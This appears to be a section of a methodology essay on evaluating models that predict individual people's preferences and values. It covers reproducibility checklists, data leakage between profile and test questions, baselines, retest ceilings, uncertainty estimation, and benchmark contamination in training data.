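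A reviewer needs the code and data to catch false answers on either checklist, and even those may not be enough. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues describe a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven. REFORMS is also limited to papers that draw a scientific conclusion from a model's performance, though its items can still be useful for papers that introduce a new method. Its creators call large general-purpose models a grey area and let authors and reviewers decide whether it applies. Many papers on personalized alignment introduce methods and use such models, so they could easily fall outside its scope on both counts.

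For preference data, both checklists lack questions about problems that come up repeatedly in this field. Five additions would cover the main ones:

- Which profile entry comes closest to giving away each test answer, and what is the score without it?
- How well does a prediction that ignores the person do?
- How consistently do people repeat their own answers?
- Do any people, questions or chatbot answers appear in both the training and test data?
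- Did a language model write, select or judge any test cases, and how is it related to the model being tested?

The info sheet's questions about duplicates and related cases partly cover the fourth addition, but its example is several records from one patient. A researcher might separate people correctly and still miss that the same texts appear on both sides of the split.

### A version for small teams

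A team with no money for new data can still do the most useful parts:

1. Write the claim in one sentence before testing.
2. Hold out whole people, and choose test questions from a topic that is absent from the profile.
3. For each test question, read the five profile questions with the most strongly correlated answers, and remove near copies.
4. Report the question average, the empty profile and the shuffled person. Shuffling requires no new model runs, because it reuses the existing predictions.
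5. Calculate uncertainty over people and questions.
6. Set aside a fifth of the people and questions at the start, and score them once.

Free software can handle most of the fifth step. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of cases. The team can run it once with people as the groups and once with questions, add the squares of the two standard errors, and subtract the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of the result is close to the correct standard error. In the invented audit, this gives 1.17 points, compared with 1.18 from the full formula. Teams that use R can adapt the short program in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), which fits a model with separate random effects for sessions and items, by replacing sessions with people.

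Without a retest, the team can't tell how much of the model's error comes from people answering inconsistently, so it shouldn't describe the model as close to human consistency. It can still report whether the profile improved the predictions and whether they fit the right person.

### Objections

Some researchers will object that values consist partly of the links between attitudes, and that strict splits remove those links. Ku and colleagues put each construct in both the profile and the test because, according to the theory of attitude constraint, a shared ideology ties people's opinions together.

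To address this, the protocol has researchers remove paraphrases first and report the score at each later stage. Holding out a whole construct also leaves its links to other constructs in place, so a model can still show that it has learned how trust relates to attitudes to risk. An early stage is enough for testing whether a model can fill gaps in a questionnaire, but a study that stops there has to limit its claim to that use.

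The second objection is right that retests are difficult and expensive. *Aplaud* (2026), which predicts people's answers to unseen survey questions, notes that people drop out, get tired of surveys and expect higher payments. But researchers can estimate a ceiling without retesting everyone. Ahn and colleagues estimated the ceiling of 61.2 percent, with an interval from 60.2 to 62.3, from the answers that the 2,058 participants in Twin-2K-500 gave twice. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of people, 100 people would give an interval of about 5 points either way, which is precise enough to show that a model at 5 percent is far below the ceiling. The people who return may be more consistent than those who don't, so researchers should compare the two groups' original answers.

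Private tests are harder to defend because outsiders can't check them for badly worded questions, wrong labels or unrepresentative samples. A team could also keep a test private to hide the test's faults. The best compromise is to let an independent group hold the test and to publish it once researchers stop using it. Until then, the team can release its code, a description of the sample and a few example questions. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues also suggest publishing a synthetic version of data that must stay private, which lets others run the code but not check the result.

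Publishing a model's training data can do more for scrutiny than publishing the test. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. The developers have since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the overlap only because Olmo's training data are public, and they can't run such a search for most of the models used in studies of values and preferences.
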